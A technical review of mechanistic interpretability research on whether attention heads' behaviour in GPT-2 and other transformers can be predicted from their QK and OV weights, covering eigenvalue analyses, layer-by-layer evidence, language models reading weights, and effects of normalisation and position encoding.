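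Kamoda and colleagues then tested whether each head's token term gives high scores to pairs of tokens that are common in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a token that precedes the current one scores higher than a token that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Head 7 reached 0.88, head 11 reached 0.81 and head 6 reached 0.79. Four heads were below 0.5, with head 5 lowest at 0.29. Heads 1 and 5 give their highest scores to copies of the current token, and a word rarely follows itself.

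This compares the weights with word statistics rather than with what the heads attend to, and these can differ. Head 6 scores well on common pairs, but on real text it spreads its attention over about 50 tokens. Its attention also depends on its position terms and the softmax.

Kamoda and colleagues tested only the position terms against actual attention. They used these terms to predict how strongly the 500th token would attend to recent positions, and compared this with average attention on OpenWebText. The prediction was good for head 7 but not for head 1. They attribute the failure to head 1's token term, which ranges from about -50 to 100, while the position term mostly stays between -40 and 0. The full formula contains both terms, so the error comes from leaving out the token term rather than from the weights.

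Normalisation raises the first token's attention score, which is negative before it is divided by σ. The first position's embedding has a much larger variance than the others, so σ is large there and the division brings the score closer to zero. Dividing by σ never changes a score's sign, but it can change which token ranks highest. For example, -6 divided by 3 is -2, which is higher than -4 divided by 1. In GPT-2, this helps some heads attend to the first token when no other token is a good match, though the position terms can outweigh the effect in longer texts.

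### What the softmax adds

An attention weight also depends on the rest of the text, through the sum in the softmax's denominator. For six of GPT-2 small's twelve first-layer heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), this sum is fairly predictable. Suppose the current token is fixed and σ is roughly constant, which is accurate to within about 15%. The exponential of each score then splits into a factor p_k for the position and a factor f_k for the token:

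```
attention to position k = p_k f_k / sum over j of (p_j f_j)
```

The weights determine both factors. In these six heads, the position factor fades gradually over about 50 tokens, so the sum in the denominator averages over many words and varies little from text to text. If the head weighted 50 independent tokens equally, the standard deviation of that average would be about a seventh of that for a single token. One ordinary text is therefore enough to estimate the denominator at each position, although a prediction that uses this estimate no longer comes from the weights alone.

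If the softmax denominator is held fixed, each head adds up one vector per token, giving less weight to tokens further back. Together, the six heads produce roughly a tally of the last 50 tokens that ignores their order. This tally predicts quite well which texts activate certain neurons in the first MLP, such as one that responds to religious writing, but its predictions of individual activations are off by about 0.5.

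The approximation is less reliable in roughly the first 50 positions, because the first token takes a large share of attention and changes the denominator. It is also less reliable for heads 6 and 8, whose denominators vary with the style of the text because head 6 attends more to keywords and head 8 to common function words. The method isn't suitable for heads 3, 4 and 7, which attend mainly to the last five tokens, or for heads 1 and 5, which attend to copies. These heads don't average over enough different tokens for the variation to cancel.

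### A head in the second layer

The clearest example beyond the first layer is L1H5, head 5 in the second layer of GPT-2 small. It attends from a word to related words, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", or from "Monday" to "Tuesday". Unusually, it doesn't attend to the word itself or to earlier copies of it. If the text contains no related word, it attends to the first token.

Replacing an earlier component's output with its average shows whether L1H5's attention pattern depends on that component. On prompts made of shuffled animals, colours, numbers and other categories, replacing the position embeddings or the first attention layer's output has almost no effect. Only the token embedding and the first MLP matter. The head's input is therefore close to a token's embedding plus the first MLP's output for that embedding. This sum, called the effective embedding, depends only on the token,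 as the ordinary embedding does.

A score table built from effective embeddings reproduces L1H5's behaviour. For "red", the highest scores go to variants of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white" rather than to "red" or "RED". Scores generally rise as two tokens' vectors become more similar, but they peak at a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and then fall. The symmetric part of the QK matrix produces this pattern by itself. The skew part changes the scores little, although its largest singular value is 1.35, compared with 1.86 for the symmetric part. This is good evidence that the weights predict which words L1H5 attends to most, but it is mostly qualitative and doesn't measure how closely the table's scores match those in the running model.

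The explanation in terms of eigenvalues is weaker. Negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part lower a token's score with itself, and 33 of L1H5's 64 largest eigenvalues by absolute value are negative. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every head, as the algebra in the previous section implies. So the full count of negative eigenvalues is the same for L1H5 as for head 1 in the first layer, which attends to copies of the current token.

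Rescaling the negative eigenvalues does change the score table as expected. Multiplying them all by a factor α below 1 raises the scores that tokens give themselves, and a factor above 1 lowers them. But the algebra guarantees this for any head:

```
self-score = P(x) - α N(x)
```

P(x) is the contribution of the positive eigenvalues, and N(x) is the absolute size of the negative contribution. Neither can be less than zero, so lowering α can never lower a token's self-score, whatever the head does on text. Related words also keep their high scores with each other, which is more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Both results come from recomputing the table, not from changing the head in the running model, so they don't show how the head's attention on text would change or whether the model's predictions would.

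A better explanation would say which directions the negative eigenvalues act on. For any two vectors x and y,

```
score(x,x) + score(y,y) - score(x,y) - score(y,x) = (x - y)^T W (x - y) / sqrt(d_head)
```

The left side is negative when the average score between the two tokens is higher than the average score of each token with itself. On the right, subtracting "blue" from "red" removes much of what they share as colours and leaves what distinguishes them. L1H5's behaviour therefore requires the differences between related words to lie mostly along directions with large negative eigenvalues. The high scores between related words would then come from positive eigenvalues acting on what the words have in common. Computing the right side for many pairs of related and unrelated words would test this.

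Eigenvalues carry some information about attention when we take their sizes into account. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, measured how much of the total size of each QK matrix's eigenvalues comes from the positive ones. This share varies between heads, unlike the count for the symmetric part. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it had a rank correlation of 0.59 with how strongly a head attends to earlier copies of the current token, and of -0.63 with how strongly it attends to the previous token, though correlations of this size leave many exceptions. The heads whose spectra most clearly indicate matching by content are mostly in the first layer.

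Li also changed QK matrices in the running model, a kind of experiment that is missing for L1H5. Removing the symmetric part from one head at a time raised the loss by 2.60 when summed over all heads, compared with 0.39 for the skew part. This supports the focus on the symmetric part, though the skew part is essential for a few heads.

### Why these predictions work

In the successful cases, the input the head uses depends only, or almost only, on the current token and its position. For a first-layer head, this is true by construction. For L1H5, it is true because the head uses little of what the first attention layer writes and the first MLP acts on each position separately. If the MLP's input depends only on the token, we can run the MLP once for each vocabulary entry and store the results.

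*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a small transformer in which the vector that the first layer contributes for each attended position is almost exactly a token vector plus a position vector. Normalisation could have mixed the two, but their interaction accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance. A first-layer head then averages these vectors over the earlier text, so a second-layer head that relies on the average receives an input that isn't in any table of single tokens.

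Even in the first layer, the weights alone can't determine whether a head's self-preference is positive or negative, because the tables include every pair of tokens but not how often each pair occurs.

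## Do the predictions weaken or reverse in later layers?

No published study seems to have compared predictions from the weights with behaviour on text for each head and reported results for every layer. Li's correlations for GPT-2 small come closest, but they pool all 144 heads. So nobody has shown that predictions generally change sign in later layers, although the algebra allows it in any ordinary head. More evidence bears on whether they weaken, but all of it is indirect. It suggests that what a head writes stays fairly predictable in the middle layers, while where it attends becomes hard to predict from tokens.

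### What a measurement by depth needs

Testing the predictions requires two measures of the same property for each head, one from its weights and one from its behaviour. For self-preference, these could be the trace of the QK matrix and the self-preference measured on ordinary text. The rank correlation between the two within each layer shows whether heads with higher predictions also have higher measured values. The prediction weakens if this correlation falls towards zero in later layers, and reverses if it is reliably negative there.

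A rank correlation only compares orderings, so it can be high even when the predicted signs are wrong. Suppose three heads have predicted self-preferences of 1, 2 and 3 and measured ones of -3, -2 and -1. The rank correlation is 1, although every predicted sign is wrong. The study should therefore also report how many heads in each layer have the predicted sign.

GPT-2 small has only 12 heads per layer, too few to estimate a layer's correlation precisely. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and an estimate of 0.59 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.87. If the true correlation were 0.3 in every layer, about two of the 12 layers would show a negative correlation by chance, which could easily be mistaken for a reversal. Testing for a single trend across all layers is better, but even a steady fall from 0.5 in the first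 layer to just below zero in the last would be barely detectable. OPT-13B, an openly released model with 40 heads in each of its 40 layers, would be a better subject because the threshold for one layer drops to about 0.31.

Pooling heads from all layers gives a larger sample, but differences between layers can produce a correlation even when the two measures are unrelated within each layer. If the 12 first-layer heads rank above all the others on both measures, and the measures are otherwise unrelated, the pooled rank correlation is about 0.23. If the heads in the first six layers rank above those in the last six in the same way, it is 0.75. Such differences could partly explain Li's correlation of 0.59 between the positive share of a head's eigenvalues and its attention to earlier copies, because the heads whose spectra most clearly indicate matching are mostly in the first layer.

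Heads in the same layer also resemble one another. Li estimates that this inflates the variance of pooled results by a factor of 3.6 to 6.9, depending on the model. With that much inflation, GPT-2 small's 144 heads carry as much information as 21 to 40 independent ones. One of Li's correlations, -0.21 across all 144 heads, has an interval from -0.51 to 0.08.

The last requirement is a baseline of random matrices. Li builds one by keeping a head's singular values and replacing its singular vectors with random ones. In GPT-2 small, 141 of the 144 heads differ clearly from their random counterparts on at least one of two spectral measures. Training has therefore arranged the weights in some way, but the arrangement may not predict attention.

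In a study by depth, the random matrices would have a further use, because even they produce a positive correlation between the trace and self-preference. All heads in a layer read the same inputs, with the same covariance S. If we treat positions as independent, as before, self-preference is proportional to tr(W S). Averaging over random orientations of W, the correlation between tr(W) and tr(W S) is

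```
tr(S) / sqrt(d * sum of squared entries of S)
```

where d is the length of the input vectors. This is 1 if the inputs vary equally in every direction. If they vary equally in a tenth of the directions and not at all in the rest, it is about 0.32. The correlation could therefore weaken with depth just because the inputs vary in fewer directions. It can't become negative this way, since tr(S) is never negative. A reliably negative correlation in a late layer would mean something more specific, namely that training had related the weights to the inputs so that the directions with the most variance tend to oppose the trace.

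### The nearest existing measurements

Li compares several types of head, measuring their behaviour on repeating sequences of random tokens. These sequences isolate each type well but aren't ordinary text. One type, the induction head, continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier, then at the next A the head attends to B and predicts B again. In GPT-2 small, the positive share of the eigenvalues correlates at 0.57 with how strongly a head behaves as an induction head, almost the same as its correlation with attention to earlier copies.

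Li predicted before the analysis that induction heads would have strongly asymmetric QK matrices, and reports that this was wrong. This is probably because an earlier head has written "the previous token was A" at the position of B, so an induction head can match A with A while attending to B. Mostly positive eigenvalues are therefore ambiguous once earlier heads have written to the residual stream. In the first layer they suggest attention to copies of the current token, but in GPT-2 small's sixth layer, where heads 1 and 5 are induction heads, they can mean attention to the tokens that followed those copies. In both cases, the positive sign correctly indicates that the head is matching like with like.

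Li does use real text for one result, a correlation of 0.66 between the skew part's share of a head's QK matrix and the asymmetry of the head's attention scores. This is a fairly strong correlation and compares weights directly with behaviour, but it again pools all layers and doesn't measure the sign of self-preference. Spectral measures are much worse at predicting which heads the model needs. Removing the skew part from head 1 in the sixth layer raises the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77, by far the largest effect of any head. Yet across the model, none of the spectral measures Li tried correlates with the size of this effect much more strongly than 0.1 in either direction.

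*The self hating attention head*, which O'Desky attributes to Migliarini, studies L1H5, a second-layer head in GPT-2 small that attends to related words but not to the word itself. The paper scores all the model's heads on prompts of shuffled words. For each word, the score is -log p, where p is the total attention on other words in the same category, so a low score means that nearly all attention goes to those words. L1H5's score is uniquely low. However, the paper analyses the eigenvalues of L1H5 only. Computing them for the other 143 heads would take little effort and would show whether heads with similar spectra behave similarly. Data from one outlier chosen for its behaviour can't show this, or how the relationship changes with depth.

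O'Desky has the opposite half, with spectra for thousands of heads and little on behaviour. Since a plain count of positive and negative eigenvalues can't change with depth, O'Desky sorts heads by the eigenvalues' sizes instead:

| Model | Positive eigenvalues outweigh | Roughly balanced | Negative eigenvalues outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| GPT-2 large | 64% | 23% | 13% |
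| OPT-13B | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23% | 55% | 22% |
| All 14 models | 57% | 29% | 14% |

O'Desky also charts how these shares vary across the layers of each model. In GPT-2 small, the categories line up well with where the heads fall when O'Desky reduces their eigenvalue distributions to a few dimensions. But both the categories and the positions come from the eigenvalues, so the match doesn't show whether they predict behaviour. O'Desky notes that such measures alone don't identify what a head computes. Negative eigenvalues outweigh positive ones in more than a quarter of GPT-2 small's heads but in only 0.3% of those in OPT-350M, so a pattern found in one model might not exist in another.

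Other spectral statistics do change with depth. In three versions of Mistral 7B, the spread of the squared singular values of QK matrices declines almost steadily from the first layer to the last. In Qwen3 14B it peaks around layers 18 and 19, while in Qwen3 32B it peaks at layers 23 and 41. In Llama 3.1 405B, the distributions have unusually thin tails from layer 33 to layer 48. These trends could help sort heads into groups, but nobody has matched the groups with what the heads do. The trends also can't reveal a reversal, because singular values contain no information about sign.

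### Predictions of what heads write

The evidence is better for OV matrices. Scores from Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, correlated strongly with heads' real outputs for most relations in Llama-3.1 8B. These correlations are across heads, so, like Li's, they could hide a layer where the method fails. Still, values this high would be hard to reach if the effect tables were informative only in the first few layers.

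OV predictions may stay accurate in later layers better than QK predictions do. A token table assumes that the head reads something close to an embedding, which becomes less true with depth. For an OV matrix, the table also assumes that the head's output goes straight to the unembedding, which becomes more accurate with depth because fewer layers remain to change the result. A QK matrix reads the residual stream on both sides, so its table loses accuracy on both and doesn't improve near the output.

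Antonym heads, a good example from the middle of a model, raise the logit of a word's opposite, such as "cold" for "hot". One way to find them is to take 54 pairs of opposites, add the first MLP's output to each word's embedding, and build a small effect table for every head. The best head in Pythia-1B is in the tenth of 16 layers, and its top word is the listed opposite for a little over 60% of the 108 words. Some of the misses are reasonable answers, such as "soft" for "loud" where the list has "quiet". Judged by eye, 11 of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters have a head like this. The two exceptions are the smallest Pythia models, whose best heads raise all words of the same category instead.

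The largest eigenvalues of these heads' OV matrices are negative and almost real, and their absolute values are close to 1. A random sample of heads doesn't have this pattern. It makes sense if two opposites share most of their meaning and differ along one direction:

```
hot  = shared + difference
cold = shared - difference
```

A matrix that keeps the part two words share and reverses their difference turns each word into the other. It would need a positive eigenvalue for the shared part and a negative one for the difference, which is similar to the explanation suggested earlier for L1H5's attention. But an attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversing directions gave no clear result, so the role of these eigenvalues is still a guess. The heads may also have to translate from embedding coordinates to unembedding coordinates, which would also affect the eigenvalues.

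The evidence for the head's role is stronger than the evidence for its eigenvalues, because ablation tests the role in the running model. The test text lists pairs of opposites, and the ablation replaces one head's output at a time with its average. In the four models with the best-scoring antonym heads, ablating the head with the highest weight-based score generally had a very large effect on the loss, and in two of the four it had the largest effect of any head. This is a good result for a weight-based prediction at this depth, but it doesn't rule out other heads that produce antonyms without standing out in the table, especially in larger models, where several heads might work together.

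Researchers have tried to read OV matrices at every depth since at least 2022, when Millidge and Black projected the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices onto the vocabulary. Many of the vectors picked out coherent groups of words, even for heads in layer 22. This is weak evidence about a head's function, because the singular vectors of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document also pick out coherent topics, and that table doesn't process anything. Removing a singular direction affected words from the expected group, but the model's final output was surprisingly hard to change, perhaps because many layers do similar work. As Li notes, Millidge and Black also reported that the method fails on QK matrices, which fits the contrast between OV and QK predictions.

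A correct reading of a head's OV weights can still lead to the wrong conclusion about the head. *An induction head in disguise* examines a head in block 5 of a character-level model. Its OV weights indicate that it copies characters, and the quotation mark boosts its own logit the most, at 0.594. This suggested that the head tracks quotation marks so the model can close them. On a handful of hand-written prompts, however, the head attended to the characters that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as an induction head does. The prediction that the head copies was right, but it was a mistake to use the most strongly boosted character to infer when it does so.

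Late heads sometimes lower the logits of tokens already in the text, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found for head 7 in GPT-2 small's eleventh layer. Negative eigenvalues in a late head's OV matrix may therefore correctly predict suppression, so they are not evidence that the prediction has reversed. Only a comparison with the head's measured effect can show a reversal.

### Language models that read weights

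Since 2026, researchers have also asked language models to interpret the weights of small networks. Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the attention and MLP weights of three character-level transformers, without the embeddings or unembeddings. In both attempts on each network, Astra listed exactly the heads that copy according to measurements of the running network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on three new networks, each with four blocks of six heads. Claude could analyse the weights in a Python session, and its answer included the measured copying head in all 15 runs.

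The 15 runs cover only three networks, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would. An answer can also list several heads, which makes it easier to include the right one than if it had to name only one. The runs test only for copying heads, which people have known how to find from OV weights since 2021, and they test what a head writes, not where it attends. Each network also has too few copying heads to show how accuracy depends on the layer.

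Kundu also checked whether Claude was reading the weights or guessing from what is common. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks in the study. But when asked which language the character-level networks had learned, it said English every time, although one had been trained on Python code and another on romaji, Japanese written in the Latin alphabet. Kundu concludes that Claude finds structure it can recognise, such as attention circuits, but falls back on prior expectations about the training data.

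In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar divide in small image classifiers, which have no attention heads. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text, with no tools. It reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling those in between, and several of its claims about the path from input to output failed when Ahmed checked them. Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal images. Claude could still tell from the weights which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it assumed the standard order. When Ahmed scrambled the values inside each weight array, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

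Most of these are single runs on a different kind of network, so they give little direct evidence about attention heads. The difficulty is familiar, though, because the outer layers connect to known inputs and outputs, while a weight in a middle layer only has meaning relative to other layers. A language model that labels heads from their weights may therefore do best on the first and last layers for reasons unrelated to the heads, so a comparison across layers would need scrambled weights as a control.

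### Heads that match meaning

For some heads, no table of tokens could predict attention, because the tokens alone don't determine it. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Those in early layers often copy literally, attending to what followed an earlier copy of the current token. Looser matching begins in the middle layers, with heads that match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

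One of these heads responds to rhyme. At "gleam", at the end of a line of poetry, it attends to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features. The top pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. Although the QK matrix matches similar sounds rather than identical tokens, the OV matrix still copies tokens exactly as in a literal induction head, so attending to the line break raises the probability of another one.

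They found the same division in a middle-layer head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions. Its OV circuit always copies content from the attended position. Its QK circuit matches features that mean, roughly, "the model has marked this as relevant", and these features are completely different for a multiple-choice question, a sentiment label and a conversation. For both heads, a table of the OV circuit's effects on tokens could be close to right, while a table of QK scores between tokens could fail to show why the head attends where it does.

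Luger and colleagues say that token-level patterns are typically harder to read in the middle layers than in early ones. One early head has three behaviours that are easy to recognise from tokens alone. It attends between newlines, between the pieces of a long word, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The comparison covers only a few case studies, and they picked the early head because its behaviours separated cleanly, so it doesn't measure how fast readability declines. The head's attention within years is strong only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention on sample texts nor the analysis of features had revealed. If the head reads little besides the tokens, a score table would show this limit, because the table includes every three-digit token.

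Another middle-layer head attends from a country to cities that aren't in it, an unusual preference that one could easily mistake for a reversed prediction. In 185 sentences that list five cities as being in the same country when one of them isn't, the head attended from the country more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities 98% of the time. The vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity is -0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is about zero. The weights cause the change of sign, as they seem to for L1H5, so an analysis of them should be able to predict it if it starts from the right vectors. Luger and colleagues took their vectors from the running model, using short prompts such as "The country" followed by a name.

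On ordinary text, the same head is much harder to follow. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. A score table can't show this effect, because its entry for "Ivory" and "a" is the same whether or not the text mentions Zambia.

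## How much of the failure comes from normalisation and position encoding?

The plain QK matrix leaves out two operations that come between the residual stream and an attention score. Nearly all current models normalise the vectors that a head reads, and most also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. Normalisation has fixed parts, which we can build into the weights, and a part that varies from token to token. As in GPT-2's first layer, the varying part can change which key scores highest but can't turn a positive score negative. Rotation can turn a positive score negative, although the weights fully determine when this happens.

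### What folding can absorb

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that only LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation σ has to happen while the model runs. Folding moves the rest into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C, and the gain is a diagonal matrix G. (RMSNorm, a common alternative, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square.) If z is a stream vector and β the LayerNorm bias, then

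```
head's input = G C z / σ + β

score * sqrt(d_head) = z_q^T (C G W_QK G C) z_k / (σ_q σ_k)
                     + β^T W_QK G C z_k / σ_k
                     + terms that are the same for every key
```

The matrix in brackets is the folded QK matrix. Any learned query bias adds to the second line.

Leaving out the centring, the gain or the bias can reverse the sign of a score. In these examples the vectors have two entries, and the scores ignore the division by σ:

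| Part left out | QK matrix | Query and key | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | identity | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 6 | -2 |
| Gain of (1, 2) | 3 and -1 on the diagonal | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | -1 |
| Bias of (0, 1) | identity | (1, 0) and (1, -3) | 1 | -1 |

The gain also changes the eigenvalues. In the second example, folding changes them from 3 and -1 to 3 and -4, so the trace goes from 2 to -1. Two people analysing the same head could therefore predict opposite signs of self-preference if only one of them folded the gain. The weighted trace, tr(W S), avoids this problem as long as the gain enters only once, through either the weights or the activation covariance S.

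### Dividing by the norm

After folding, only σ_q and σ_k are missing from the weights. Both are positive, so without bias terms they can't change the sign of a score. For a given query, σ_q divides every key's score by the same number, which makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing the order of the keys.

Dividing each raw score by the key's σ_k can change the order of the keys, because σ_k is proportional to the norm of the key's (centred) stream vector. Suppose two keys have raw scores of 4 and 3 and norms of 8 and 4. Dividing by the norms gives 0.5 and 0.75, so the second key gets more attention. Two positive scores swap places only if the higher-scoring key's norm exceeds the other's by a larger factor than its score does. A positive score always stays above a negative one.

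Self-preference is a difference between scores, so a change in their order can reverse it. If a token's score for itself is 4 and its score for another token is 3, the difference is 1 before the division and -0.25 after it. But the average over many tokens would reverse only if long vectors differed systematically from short ones in their scores for themselves.

How much norms vary depends on the model. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) measures them in a ten-layer model trained to add and subtract whole numbers, weighting each vector by the attention it received and leaving out the first token. About 90% of the norms were within 20% of the median for the head. Two norms in that range differ by a factor of at most 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, so a key whose raw score is more than 1.5 times another's still scores higher after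 normalisation. In two other versions of the model, the spread was up to about 30%, which raises that factor to about 1.9.

The first token is an exception in language models. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that its norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, and is typically close to ten times that of other tokens. Scores computed from raw stream vectors, without the division that normalisation applies, will therefore be much too large in magnitude for this token.

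### Interference through a shared norm

Normalisation also makes a head sensitive to information that its weights ignore. Suppose a stream vector is the sum of three parts, one each for the token's position, its identity and the previous token. A head's weights can select the position part by sending the other two to zero. But the head's input is normalised, so it gets the position part divided by the length of the whole sum. Two tokens in the same position then produce keys of different lengths if their identities differ.

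Menary and colleagues proved that heads can read separate parts of a token's representation independently only if each part has a constant length and is at right angles to the others. Otherwise the parts interfere through a common factor in the attention scores. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token can tolerate small changes in the norms, because that token still has the highest score. A large enough change makes the attention jump to a different token, which they call circuit collapse. Changing the query's norm can't cause this by itself.

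The interference was simulated by adding random noise to the lengths of queries and keys, not observed directly. In the main model, when a head gave one token at least 95% of its attention, noise of 11% made the attention jump to another token in 1% of cases. The other two versions reached 1% with noise of 7.5% and 5.5%. Such heads are therefore fairly robust, and a prediction that ignores σ_k would usually still pick the right token.

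Attention seems more fragile when it is spread over several tokens. Adding only 1% noise to the queries, keys and values in every layer reduced the main model's accuracy by at least 10%. Noise on queries and keys did much more damage when applied to heads with spread-out attention than to concentrated heads. Menary and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because heads with spread-out attention are more common or matter more to the model. Natural differences in norm of up to 20% also don't necessarily make the heads unpredictable, because training presumably adapted the weights to those differences, whereas the noise was new to the model and unrelated to the text.

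### A preference for recent tokens

Dividing by the norm can create an attention pattern that does not appear in any QK matrix. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied random vectors passed through stacked attention layers with no learned weights, MLPs or position encoding.

In the first layer, such a model has no reason to prefer one earlier position to another. But each position's output is an average over itself and everything before it, so later positions average over more vectors. The differences between those vectors partly cancel, which leaves later positions with shorter averages. In the second layer, the dot product between a query at position i and an earlier key at position j turns out not to depend on j. The only thing that distinguishes the keys is the division by their length:

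```
score of key j for query i = g(i) / |x_j|
```

Here g(i) depends only on the query. Later keys are shorter, so they score higher.

Kim and colleagues measured this as the chance that the later of two earlier keys has the higher score. A value of 0.5 means no preference. These are their results for vectors of length 16, with "similar" inputs having an average cosine similarity of about 0.5:

| Setting | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
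|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated inputs, no LayerNorm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated inputs, LayerNorm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Similar inputs, LayerNorm | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Similar inputs, LayerNorm, residual connection | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Without LayerNorm, the preference for early tokens is almost total by the fourth layer, but adding LayerNorm removes it or turns it into a preference for recent tokens. The effect grows with depth in both cases, which could make predictions worse in later layers.

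The effect is much weaker in wider models. In the setting with residual connections, the fourth-layer value falls to 0.61 when the vectors have length 64. At a length of 1,024, the second layer shows no preference to four decimal places. Kim and colleagues argue that in a model with many heads the relevant number is the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small, but they did not simulate such a model. A trained head could also have learned weights that cancel or outweigh the effect. The effect is a plausible source of small errors in predicted attention, but nobody has measured how large these errors are in a real language model.

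### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Removing the division by σ should do serious damage if attention depends heavily on it. Heimersheim (2024) removed it from GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, and Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, which made the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they removed one normalisation at a time and let the model adjust through further training.

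The table gives the increase in loss over the best comparison model, which was either the original or one that received the same extra training with its LayerNorm intact:

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The filter removes texts with characters absent from OpenWebText. Without it, GPT-2 XL's average loss on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, rises to 130 because the model is extremely overconfident on just three sequences.

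When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation before queries and keys, the loss spiked only slightly during training. Removing it before the MLPs caused the largest spikes. In some runs, they could even remove the query-key normalisation from all layers at once, so the heads evidently can work without it. But the extra training changed the weights, and an added penalty pushed all tokens towards the same norm. A small loss therefore doesn't show that one could ignore σ in the original models.

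The first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 in the changed model, but the share of heads that gave this token at least 30% of their attention only fell from 55% to 45%. Most of that attention must therefore have a cause other than an unusually long vector.

Baroni and colleagues then tested whether interpretability methods work better without LayerNorm. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its output by the unembedding, with the final σ held fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimates differed from the true effects by 49% of the average effect size. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero, which follows from the algebra. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt. Its errors probably come from other non-linear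 parts of the model, such as the softmax and the MLPs.

Predictions from OV matrices can have the same error as direct logit attribution, because effect tables also treat the final normalisation as a fixed scale. This can give a head's effect the wrong sign. Suppose the final stream vector would be (2, 0) without a certain head, the head adds (1, 4), and a token's logit is the first entry divided by the vector's length. The total is (3, 4), which has length 5, so direct logit attribution gives the head an effect of 1/5, or 0.2. But the logit is 3/5 with the head and 2/2 without it, so the head actually lowers it by 0.4. Most of what the head writes is in the second entry, which lengthens the vector and so shrinks the first entry after normalisation. The 49% is an average size of error, so it doesn't show how often the sign is wrong.

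### Query-key normalisation

Some models normalise a second time, after W_Q and W_K. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides each head's query and key by their own root mean square and multiplies them by learned gains. If r_q and r_k are the root mean squares and D is a diagonal matrix with the products of the two gains, the score becomes

```
score = x_q^T (W_Q^T D W_K) x_k / (r_q r_k sqrt(d_head))
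```

We can fold the gains into the QK matrix by using W_Q^T D W_K. If we leave them out, the sign can be wrong, as with LayerNorm's gain. The divisors are again positive, but unlike LayerNorm's σ, they depend on W_Q and W_K separately, so we can't compute them from the product of the two matrices.

Take a head with two dimensions and gains of 1. Let W_Q and W_K both be the identity in one version of the head. In another, let W_Q have 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and W_K have 0.5 and 2. The QK matrix is the identity in both versions, so without query-key normalisation they would behave identically. For the query vector (1, 1), the normalised scores are these, up to a constant factor:

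| Key vector | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The order is reversed even though the QK matrix is the same. These models mostly lose the freedom to multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix and compensate in W_K. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) similarly note in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* that query-key normalisation obstructs such changes of basis more than LayerNorm does.

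If there are no key biases, doubling x_k also doubles r_k, so the length of the stream vector no longer complicates the score. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) adds that the learned gain can't restore the length information, because the gain is the same for every token. The paper also describes QUEST, which normalises only the keys, so a long query still makes attention sharper.

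The analysis is harder still when a model uses one divisor for a whole layer. According to *SwiftQK* (2026), several recent series of open models do this. All the heads in the layer then contribute to r_q and r_k, so predicting one head's scores requires the query and key weights of the others.

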